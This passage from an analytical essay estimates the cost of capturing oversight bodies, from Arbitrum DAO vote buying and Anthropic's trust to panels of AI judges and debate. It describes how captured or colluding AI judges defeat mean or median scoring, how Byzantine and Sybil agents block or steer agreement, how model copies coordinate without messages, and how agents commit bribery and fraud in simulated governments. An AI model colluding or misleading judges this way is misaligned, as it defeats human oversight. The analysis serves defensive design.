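This ratio is right only for a buyer who would have received all the pay and done none of the work. Schiarizzi said he hadn't asked for the votes, and he called vote buying "underpriced and risky". He lost the election, although CryptoSlate wrote about the seat as if it were his. A post in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, reports that 12 candidates competed for three seats and that the purchased votes lifted him only into the top five. Even so, a buyer who stood to collect the full 66 ETH would have broken even with a 7.6% chance of winning.

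The same post points out that the votes could have been decisive if the committee had had five seats. It proposes a cap on how many votes one voter can give to a single candidate, with the excess going to the voter's other choices. A cap of 10 million would have forced LobbyFi to spread its votes. A buyer could get around the cap by renting votes from several sellers, though there were few in 2025.

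Taking over the treasury would have been much harder than winning a seat. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be reasonably sure of passing a malicious proposal, while vote sellers and lenders together could supply about 75 million. LobbyFi also refuses to sell votes on proposals that its team considers harmful, so an attacker might want to influence that team too.

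Several delegates opposed a ban on vote buying. In *DAO Discussion*, the governance team of Lampros DAO argued that open sales had let everyone see who bought votes and for whom. Others feared that a ban would lead people to trade votes in secret. One group wanted the code of conduct to stop delegates from using purchased votes solely for their own benefit. Arbitrum's token pays its holders no income, so renting out votes is one of the few ways to earn something from it.

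### A test on the Security Council

Arbitrum's Security Council has more power than the oversight committee. Its 12 members each hold a cryptographic key, and Tally explains that any nine of them can change the network's software immediately. An attacker would therefore need nine seats to push through a change, but only four to block one:

12 − 9 + 1 = 4

Tally lists a threshold of seven seats for non-urgent changes, with about two weeks of delays. Six seats are needed to block such a change. ChainSecurity reviewed a proposal to raise the seven-seat threshold to nine as well, which would make it harder to pass a malicious change but easier to block a useful one.

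Later in 2025, blockful, which studies DAO security, paid LobbyFi 1.4 ETH for votes for itself in a Security Council election and announced the purchase within minutes. In blockful, in *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security*, the company said it wanted to show that the risk was real and would by default resign if it won. A single seat would not have let it pass or block anything. Delegates who had not yet voted then pushed blockful out of the top six, and it did not win a seat.

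The delegates disagreed about whether the test was justified. Supporters argued that a successful purchase would only have revealed an existing weakness, and that finding it cheaply was better than waiting for an attacker. Some wanted blockful to keep the seat, since the council would benefit from someone who understood such attacks. Another participant, dzack23, objected that even a quick resignation would leave the council one member short or force it to change keys an extra time.

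Entropy, another participant in Arbitrum's governance, was the harshest critic. It accused blockful of creating the danger it now wanted to research, and said a victory could have looked to the market like a successful attack. It also said blockful's promise to resign came only under pressure. In reply, blockful said the offer was in the first version of its post. It had raised the risk with the Arbitrum Foundation months earlier, and its request for a research grant had failed.

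Blockful's record of warnings makes its stated motives more believable, but the election was a poor test of the defences. The company announced what it had done while there was still time to outvote it, and a real attacker would have kept quiet.

The company estimated in its research that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million tokens, worth $8.5 million. That estimate looks plausible, since the leading candidate in the next election received 25.19 million weighted votes, according to BeInCrypto's *ArbitrumDAO Sends ARB Price Soaring With New Security Council Election* (2026). But an attacker who resold the tokens at a 10% loss would lose only $850,000 on one seat and $3.4 million on four.

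Four seats could be worth a great deal to a thief. In 2026 the council froze more than 30,000 ETH connected with an attack on a service called Kelp, as The Defiant's *Arbitrum DAO Elects Six New Security Council Members Amid Ongoing Kelp Fallout* reports. DEXTools' *Arbitrum DAO Elects New Security Council May 21, 2026* (2026) values the frozen currency at about $71 million. If the freeze needed nine signatures, a thief who already controlled four seats could have prevented it:

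C / V = $3.4 million / $71 million = 0.05

This case favours the attacker. It assumes that four dishonest candidates pass the identity checks and that somebody can buy 120 million tokens, about a third of all those delegated when Colebrander and Nave wrote, without moving the price much. Nobody has shown that this is possible. But C would have to be about 20 times higher to make the attack unprofitable.

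Arbitrum has since adopted an election reform, proposed by Frisson, in *[CONSTITUTIONAL] AIP*, under which members serve two years instead of one and candidates need half as many votes to qualify for the ballot. Longer terms give an attacker fewer chances to win a seat, but each seat is worth more because control lasts longer.

An attacker can also capture a panel by gaining the power to dismiss its members. Blockful found that the exchange Binance held more than 800 million tokens and warned that a single holder of that size could vote members off the council. Binance has shown no sign of wanting to do this, but anyone who stole its tokens or gained control of the company might.

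### Panel size and random selection

An attacker can't buy a particular reviewer in advance if nobody knows who will sit on the panel. Suppose an organisation draws five reviewers at random from a large pool, and the attacker already controls 20% of the pool. The chance of a captured majority is the chance of drawing three, four or five of the attacker's people:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

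That is 5.8% for one case. Over 12 cases, the chance that the attacker controls at least one panel is:

1 − (1 − 0.058)¹² = about 51%

A developer that could withdraw and resubmit an application would get a newly drawn panel each time, so 12 attempts at the same approval would give it roughly even odds of success. A rule that sends resubmitted applications back to the original panel would prevent this.

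Larger panels help considerably if the attacker's share of the pool is small:

| Panel size | Captured majority in one case | At least one in 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 51% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 21% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 1% |

Enlarging a panel does little to protect it when the pool of reviewers is already badly compromised. If the attacker controls 40% of the pool, they capture a majority of a five-person panel 32% of the time and a majority of a 21-person panel 17% of the time.

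Random selection raises C only if the attacker has to act before the draw. Suppose panels of five are drawn from a pool of 500 people and decide by majority, and each person would accept a $50,000 bribe. Bribing 20% of the pool costs $5 million, and over 12 cases the attacker would control about 0.7 panels on average, or one for every $7.2 million spent. If the organisation publishes the five names a month before the vote, the attacker can wait and bribe three of them for $150,000. An attacker who acts before the draw also has to approach 100 people without being reported. If each has a 1% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody does is about 37%.

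For advanced AI, the pool of reviewers may be too small for this to work well. The EU's panel has 60 experts, and a company could learn a good deal about each of them. Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

In *A capture theory of committees* (2018), the economists Álvaro Name-Correa and Huseyin Yildirim argue that a committee can be worth having because it costs more to capture than one person, and not only because several people know more than one. It may therefore make sense to add members who contribute no new information. In their model, the best size grows with the stake of the outsider trying to capture the committee and with how easily members can be corrupted. A panel that approves frontier models should therefore be larger than one that approves minor software updates,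 even if the same three experts could judge both.

Extra members raise the cost of capture only if the attacker has to pay for their votes or runs a risk in approaching them. A briber who can ensure that no single vote decides the outcome may pay a large panel no more than a small one. Name-Correa and Yildirim find that keeping members anonymous and holding them accountable for their votes helps. Doing both in public is hard, but an organisation could keep the names secret until after the decision and then publish them with the votes.

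### Who pays the reviewer

Ordinary pay can also capture reviewers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement.

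For the other 233 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditing firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives affected reporting even within the same firm.

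The cost to the plants of capturing their auditors, C, was close to zero, because they had to pay for an audit anyway and an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. A designer who looked only for bribes would have missed this kind of capture.

An AI developer could have the same hold over an evaluator. Suppose an auditing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years if its reports are favourable. The firm would lose $10 million by honestly reporting a failure, and the developer could get a false pass without paying more than the fees it would owe any auditor.

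Some current arrangements leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks companies to appoint independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is willing to accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company to check its safety. This gives evaluators a better view but makes them dependent on the company for access and perhaps for their next job. The Gujarat results suggest that someone other than the company should select evaluators, pay them and decide whether to renew their contracts.

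An AI version of the Gujarat system could charge every developer a levy, pay evaluators from the common fund, and have a public body assign them at random. A second team would repeat a sample of the tests. This should work best for tests with reproducible results, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions under a fixed set of attacks. It would work less well for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because two honest evaluators could disagree and there would be no correct result to check them against.

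Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditing firms. If only three firms can evaluate a frontier model, each will do about a third of a developer's audits, and the developer has reason to stay on good terms with all of them. The experiment also made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain if a government adopted only the central fund. Independent checks may be essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee could otherwise save money by barely doing the work.

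### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small panel that holds a single special share, which lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust is meant to be independent, with trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

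The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% no matter how many shares they own, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neither special share gives its holders any of the profits.

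An attacker can't gain control by buying shares, so the methods that worked against Beanstalk and Compound wouldn't work here. Even an investor who bought every share with an ordinary vote would have a minority of the general vote and no say over the trust's four directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the large outside investors, Amazon with 14.6% of the company and Google with 13.4%, hold non-voting shares.

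An attacker would have to target the trustees instead. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the share sale, so three trustees form a majority whether or not somebody fills the vacancy. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. At the offer price of $83, that makes the whole company worth about $1.4 trillion. Nobody could pocket that sum by capturing the trust. But suppose a captured board could make one decision worth 1% of it, or $14 billion, to a rival or an investor. For the capture ratio to reach 1, each trustee would have to cost:

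$14 billion / 3 = $4.7 billion

No trustee's vote can plausibly cost that much. If each trustee would risk their reputation for $100 million, C would be $300 million and the ratio would be 0.02. Almost any panel of people would fail the test at this scale, because the company's value is unrelated to what its overseers stand to lose.

The attacker would still face several obstacles after bribing the trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to install compliant directors, who would then have to overrule the executives while founders, employees and journalists watched. Even so, at a cost of $300 million, the attempt would be profitable on average if its chance of success were above about 2%. Secrecy may be the attacker's biggest problem, since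 the trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and any sudden change to the board would make news.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board, so capture by appointment would have to start with the sitting trustees. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Three captured trustees could fill vacancies with allies and keep control for years. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

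Pay gives an outsider less influence. The trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares, so a decision that raises the share price doesn't make them richer. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this as the reason they can weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. Suppliers may have more influence over the company itself. Zinner notes that some have contracts that set conditions on Anthropic's financing, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

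Defenders also point out that the structure lets directors refuse a high bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), compares it with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, where the offer was so high that the directors had a duty to accept it whatever they thought of the buyer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also consider its public purpose, and a high bid alone would not oblige them to sell.

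Critics have concentrated on who can overrule the trust. In Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), people who helped to design the trust described stockholders' power to change it by a large majority as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company knew the exact terms. Shortly before the filing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) still called for Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Mowshowitz, who read the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance but doubts that it is one for AI safety.

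If founders and employees can overrule the trust, an attacker would have reason to target them too. Capturing three trustees may achieve nothing if founders and employees object, and an attacker who has their support may not need the trustees. The power to overrule also protects the company from a trust that has gone wrong, so removing it would make the trustees more powerful and more valuable to capture.

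In 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Stokel-Walker, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has since gained explicit authority to stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee ever used that power on a valuable model, its members could face the same kind of pressure, and applying it would cost an outsider far less than bribing them.

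## Panels of AI judges and agreement among AI agents

An AI judge has no career or reputation to lose, so the penalties that make a human reviewer expensive to bribe apply only to the people who run the AI. Designers often add more judges to compensate, but this raises the cost of capture, C, only if the attacker needs several judges and has to capture each one separately.

### Mean and median

Suppose three AI judges mark a system out of 10 and the pass mark is 5. Two honest judges give 4 and a captured judge gives 10:

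mean = (4 + 4 + 10) / 3 = 6

median = 4

An attacker needs to capture one judge if the panel uses the mean score, but two if it uses the median. The gap widens in larger panels. Passing requires one extra point per judge, and each captured judge adds six points to the total, so an attacker needs to capture only a sixth of the judges if the panel uses the mean.

| Judges | Captures needed under the mean | Captures needed under the median |
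|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 15 | 3 | 8 |
| 21 | 4 | 11 |

If each judge costs $50,000 to capture, C for a panel of nine is $100,000 under the mean and $250,000 under the median. As with Bittensor's stake-weighted median, a captured minority can still shift the median when honest judges disagree. For example, if nine honest judges would give 3, 3, 4, 4, 4.8, 5.2, 6, 6 and 7, the median is 4.8. Capturing one judge and changing its score from 3 to 10 raises the median to 5.2.

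Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, examine panels that report the mean of their judges' scores. They use a contamination model from statistics, in which a judge usually gives each item a score that is right on average, with some random error. With probability α, however, the score comes from an arbitrary source. This covers a judge whose unreadable output counts as zero, one that gives everybody top marks, and one that an attacker controls. They prove that the mean's error has no upper limit under this model, however many judges there are, because a single score can be arbitrarily far off.

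The proof depends on an unlimited scoring scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge among 21 can move the mean score by less than half a point, which can change the result only for a system close to the pass mark.

Their alternative, RoPoLL, uses the geometric median. Judges often score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and clarity, so each verdict is a point in several dimensions. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the verdicts. Its breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted verdicts that can push the result arbitrarily far. That share is half the panel, rounded up, which means two judges out of three or five out of nine.

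Acharya and colleagues tested RoPoLL with 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. They formed committees of three models, had the committees rate answers from three public collections, and replaced up to 50% of the scores at random.

RoPoLL's most dramatic improvement over the mean is its least useful result. When 40% of the scores came from far outside the 0 to 4 scale, the mean had a typical error of 4,951 points and RoPoLL had one of 9.2. Any program could reject scores that are off the scale, and an error of 9.2 is useless on a four-point scale. At that rate of corruption, at least two of the three judges are corrupt in 35% of cases, and two corrupt judges are more than the breakdown point allows.

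The other tests are closer to what a real panel might face. When 30% of the verdicts were random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks, RoPoLL's typical error was 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the mean of the same three judges. When the corrupted scores were all zeros, or the opposite of the right answer, the two rules differed by at most 0.3 points in the committee that Acharya and colleagues studied most closely. With no corruption, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. RoPoLL therefore reduces error under some kinds of corruption and adds little when there is none. However, these tests corrupted scores at random, and a real attacker would choose which judges to capture and coordinate them.

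Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested a coordinated attack on a system that also uses the geometric median. Eight honest AI evaluators scored several answers to a question on five criteria, alongside captured evaluators that gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to the others. The system chose an honest answer with up to six captured evaluators but chose the planted answer with seven, which is still a minority of the 15.

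A likely reason is that the captured evaluators all gave the same scores and the honest ones did not. Every verdict pulls the geometric median towards itself with equal force. Seven identical verdicts pull in exactly the same direction, while eight scattered ones partly cancel out. Acharya and colleagues give a limit for this effect. If all the honest verdicts lie within a distance r of the truth, and a share α of the panel is captured, the geometric median lies within:

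r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

That is 1.15r when a third of the panel is captured and about 2.1r when seven of 15 judges are. An ordinary median of the total scores might still have favored the correct answer. If the honest scores were the same as in Jo and Park's printed example, a correct answer would have won by 66 points to 39. The geometric median is better at discounting verdicts whose scores look odd only in combination, but the ordinary median looks safer when there is a single pass mark and the judges collude.

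### Shared errors and the effective size of a panel

Nine judges who tend to make the same mistakes provide fewer than nine independent opinions. Statisticians estimate how many with this formula, where N is the number of judges and g is the average correlation between their errors:

effective panel size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × g)

If the errors are unrelated, g is 0 and the effective size is N. If they are identical, g is 1 and the effective size is 1. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5:

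9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8

Averaging the scores of these nine judges removes only as much random error as averaging the scores of 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/g, which is 2 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Established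 methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective size |
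|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Buying models from several companies is therefore a weak safeguard. An earlier comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), found that when two models were both wrong on a standard set of tests, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and sharing a developer added only about two percentage points. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, mixing strong and weak models increased independence more than mixing companies did, but slightly reduced accuracy. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the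 three frontier models from different companies.

The formula describes random error and is only a rough guide to deliberate capture. If nine companies run the nine judges and the majority decides, an attacker has to bribe five companies, even if the models are so similar that the panel's effective size is 1.8. Judges whose errors are unrelated on ordinary material may also share a weakness that shows up only when somebody looks for it. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges failed together, the measured correlation could fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable. A captured minority might therefore make a panel look more diverse.

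Shared weaknesses matter most when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 30% chance of misleading any one judge. If nine judges err independently, an attempt misleads a majority about 10% of the time, so the attacker spends about $10,000 per success. If they always err together, the chance is 30% and the cost falls to about $3,300. Bribing five operators at $50,000 each would cost $250,000. C, the cost of the cheapest method, is therefore about $3,300, the same as with a single judge.

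### Limits on Byzantine participants

The judges described so far work separately, and a program combines their scores. In other designs, the agents exchange messages until they agree, which gives a Byzantine agent more ways to interfere.

The classical result, which Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate, is that N agents can guarantee agreement despite B Byzantine ones only if:

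N ≥ 3B + 1

Three agents can't tolerate even one Byzantine agent among them. Suppose the Byzantine agent tells the first honest agent "approve" and the second "reject". When the honest agents compare what they heard, neither can tell whether the Byzantine agent sent different messages or the other honest agent is misreporting. With a fourth agent, the honest ones can follow the majority of the reports. Ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine ones, but nine can tolerate only two.

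The limit is one half if everybody sees the same votes, for instance because a program publishes them. A Byzantine agent then can't tell different agents different things, and the median stays within the range of the honest scores as long as honest agents are a majority. No rule can help beyond one half, because the captured agents could vote exactly as honest ones would if the truth were different.

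If capturing each of nine agents costs $50,000, an attacker can remove the guarantee of agreement by capturing three, for $150,000. Controlling the median takes five captures, for $250,000. Both figures assume that the honest agents follow a suitable procedure, which language models often don't do when left to negotiate.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with. The agents had no reason to prefer any particular number.

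Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Groups of four agreed 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 agreed 33.3% of the time. Merely mentioning in the instructions that Byzantine agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The experimenters then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones and ran each combination 25 times. Most failures were stalemates, and the honest agents seldom settled on an improper number. But the Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement, not to bring about a particular result. The experiment shows that one agent can easily block a decision, but it is weak evidence of how hard it is to steer the outcome. Agents that discuss a question may also be easier to steer than agents that vote separately. *Risks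 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Cui and Du in which a compromised minority drew the other agents towards an attacker's chosen answer.

Software can fix much of the stalling. Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents running a small Llama model, and agreement often failed even when the number of Byzantine agents was well within the one-third limit. In one set of ten runs with two Byzantine agents, the honest agents agreed only once. Anand and Pappas then had a program discard the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, removing as many from each end as there were Byzantine agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. It stayed there when the program assumed six Byzantine agents but there were only four, two or none. A designer therefore needs only an upper estimate of the number of Byzantine agents.

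The filter worked partly because the Byzantine agents proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler attacker could stay within the range of the honest agents' proposals. Both studies also used only small models, and frontier models might agree more reliably. Even so, an oversight panel has little reason to let its agents negotiate a verdict if a program can collect and count their separate votes.

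### Cheap identities

Limits of one third or one half give little protection if an attacker can add agents at will. In a Sybil attack, one participant pretends to be many. Suppose ten honest agents vote in a system that anyone may join. Five false identities are enough to reach the one-third limit, and 11 outvote the honest agents. At five cents per identity, the cost of capture, C, is 55 cents.

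Such prices are realistic. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public registry that lets AI agents on several blockchains look up one another's reputation. More than 170,000 agents joined it between January and May 2026, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration with a live service behind it. Faking or destroying an agent's reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about 0.3 cents on Base, a cheaper network.

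Attackers, or at least people with something to promote, already seem to be using false identities. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, for behaving like coordinated false identities. When they removed those reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on the Base blockchain had no valid ratings left. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports that security researchers traced over 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents each.

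A closed panel avoids this problem, but whoever admits the agents becomes a target, as with appointments to a human panel.

### Acting together without a bribe

Copies of one model tend to reach the same verdict when given the same instructions and evidence, even without a bribe or a secret agreement. Some can coordinate even when they see different things.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game for two players who can't talk beforehand. The first player sees a cat or a dog, and the second has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can give up five points to show the animal to the second, or can switch on a light without losing points, but the light has no agreed meaning. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and also read it that way, so two copies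 could score the full 10 points. It did badly when paired with other models, which read the light differently.

Other models lacked such a consistent habit. GPT-5.2 paid to show the animal about 75% of the time when it didn't know who its partner was. After Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it paid only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. Copies can therefore act together without a message or a bribe, but designers can't assume that they will or that they won't. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits for collusion among agents given ordinary instructions, also found differences between models.

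If copies of an AI model distort a vote on their own, that is not capture, because no outsider arranged it. But an outsider who learns that they do this can exploit it without spending anything.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, looked for misconduct in simulated governments. Between 21 and 28 agents played institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, under one of three constitutions. A separate AI judge read 28,112 pieces of the transcripts. The table gives the share of runs in which the judge found at least one clear case of misconduct such as bribery, theft, fraud or favouritism. The column headings describe the constitutions, which Vedanta and Kumaraguru labelled communist, socialist and US federal. They did not intend them as models of real countries.

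| Model | Concentrated executive | Elected parliament, mixed economy | Separate branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the constitution matters more than the choice of model, except for models that misbehave whatever the rules. Their figures support this only weakly. Under the concentrated executive, rates range from 10% to 100% between models, a wider range than any one model shows across the three constitutions. Each figure also comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so one run can shift it by about ten percentage points. Vedanta and Kumaraguru suggest that more capable models can overwhelm the rules, but Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B,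 and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates under two of the three constitutions.

The AI judge was reasonably accurate. In a sample of 200 pieces, people agreed with 82% of its accusations, and it caught 74% of the cases they had identified. But the experiment had no outside briber with something to gain, so it measured how readily the agents misbehaved, not how much it would cost to make them misbehave. An agent that takes bribes in a simulation might be cheap to capture in practice, but nobody has measured the cost.

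### What stake and reputation add

Stake weighting solves the problem of cheap identities, because splitting $1 million of stake among 1,000 agents gives the owner no extra votes. C then depends on the price of stake instead of the price of an identity. Stake weighting also has the weaknesses of token voting, since an attacker may be able to rent the stake or resell it afterwards.

Reputation weighting makes newcomers earn their influence. One system that Jo and Park describe accepts an answer only when agents with more than two thirds of the honest agents' total reputation support it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes tiers in which every new agent starts with a small weight, but acknowledges that this limits the influence of each identity, not the combined influence of many. If 20 established agents have a weight of 1 each and newcomers have 0.05, then 401 newcomers outvote them.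 At five cents per identity, those newcomers cost about $20. The system would also have to limit how quickly new agents can join.

An attacker may be able to buy a reputation instead of earning one. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the agent's ratings stay attached to the token. The buyer could replace the model behind the identity and vote with the old model's reputation. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address replaced code. If the reputation survives the attack, the buyer can resell the identity, and the cost of capture, C, is only the loss on resale.

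Ratings are harder to fake if they depend on real payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, to rate service providers by their links to providers that a buyer already trusted. In simulated attacks on the ratings that 813 buyers saw, manipulation cost 20% of what those buyers had spent. This made manipulation about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. However, it ties the cost of capture (C) to the buyers' spending, which may be unrelated to the value of a later decision. If the buyers had spent $100,000, manipulating their ratings would cost $20,000, even if the highest-rated agents then sat on a panel deciding on a $10 million deployment.

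Penalties can increase what an agent loses by misbehaving. *Fortytwo* (2025), a system in which models rank one another's answers, cuts an agent's reputation to zero if it falls below a threshold, and the agent must then pass a test with known answers to return. But honest agents can't tell a faulty agent from a malicious one, as *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) assumes in its model of attacks. A rule that punishes unusual verdicts will therefore sometimes punish an honest agent that noticed what the others missed. If all the agents make the same mistake, none stands out, so none loses stake or reputation, even if an attacker caused the mistake.

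## Judges of AI debates

Unlike a panel of similar agents, debate gives one AI system a reason to expose another's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and the developer trains both on the verdicts.

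Capturing a debate judge means misleading the judge into backing a false answer. The cost of capture, C, is mainly the computing time needed to find a false case that the judge will accept and that can survive the opponent's reply. C therefore depends on whether Irving and colleagues' central claim holds, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

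The theoretical argument replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve in that time. With one adviser to propose solutions, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Irving and colleagues prove that with two opposed debaters who play perfectly, a suitable polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

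One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater gives a false total for the primes up to about a billion and says how many fall in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the challenger points to it. The first debater then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, the two are arguing over a single number, and the judge has only had to check some additions and test whether that number is prime. This process always exposes a false total, so C is infinite.

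But the challenger has to know which half is wrong, and may have to count the primes to find out. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always do this. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of points a judge must inspect in a debate is proportional to the logarithm of the question's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of work. But when a verdict depends on so few checks, a mistake in one of them can make it wrong.

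### What a lie costs and what its refutation costs

A debater may know that an argument is false without being able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate (BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* reproduces their report). They had no fix for this "obfuscated argument" problem. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and neither side can tell which, a challenger who picks a step at random will expose the error 0.1% of the time.

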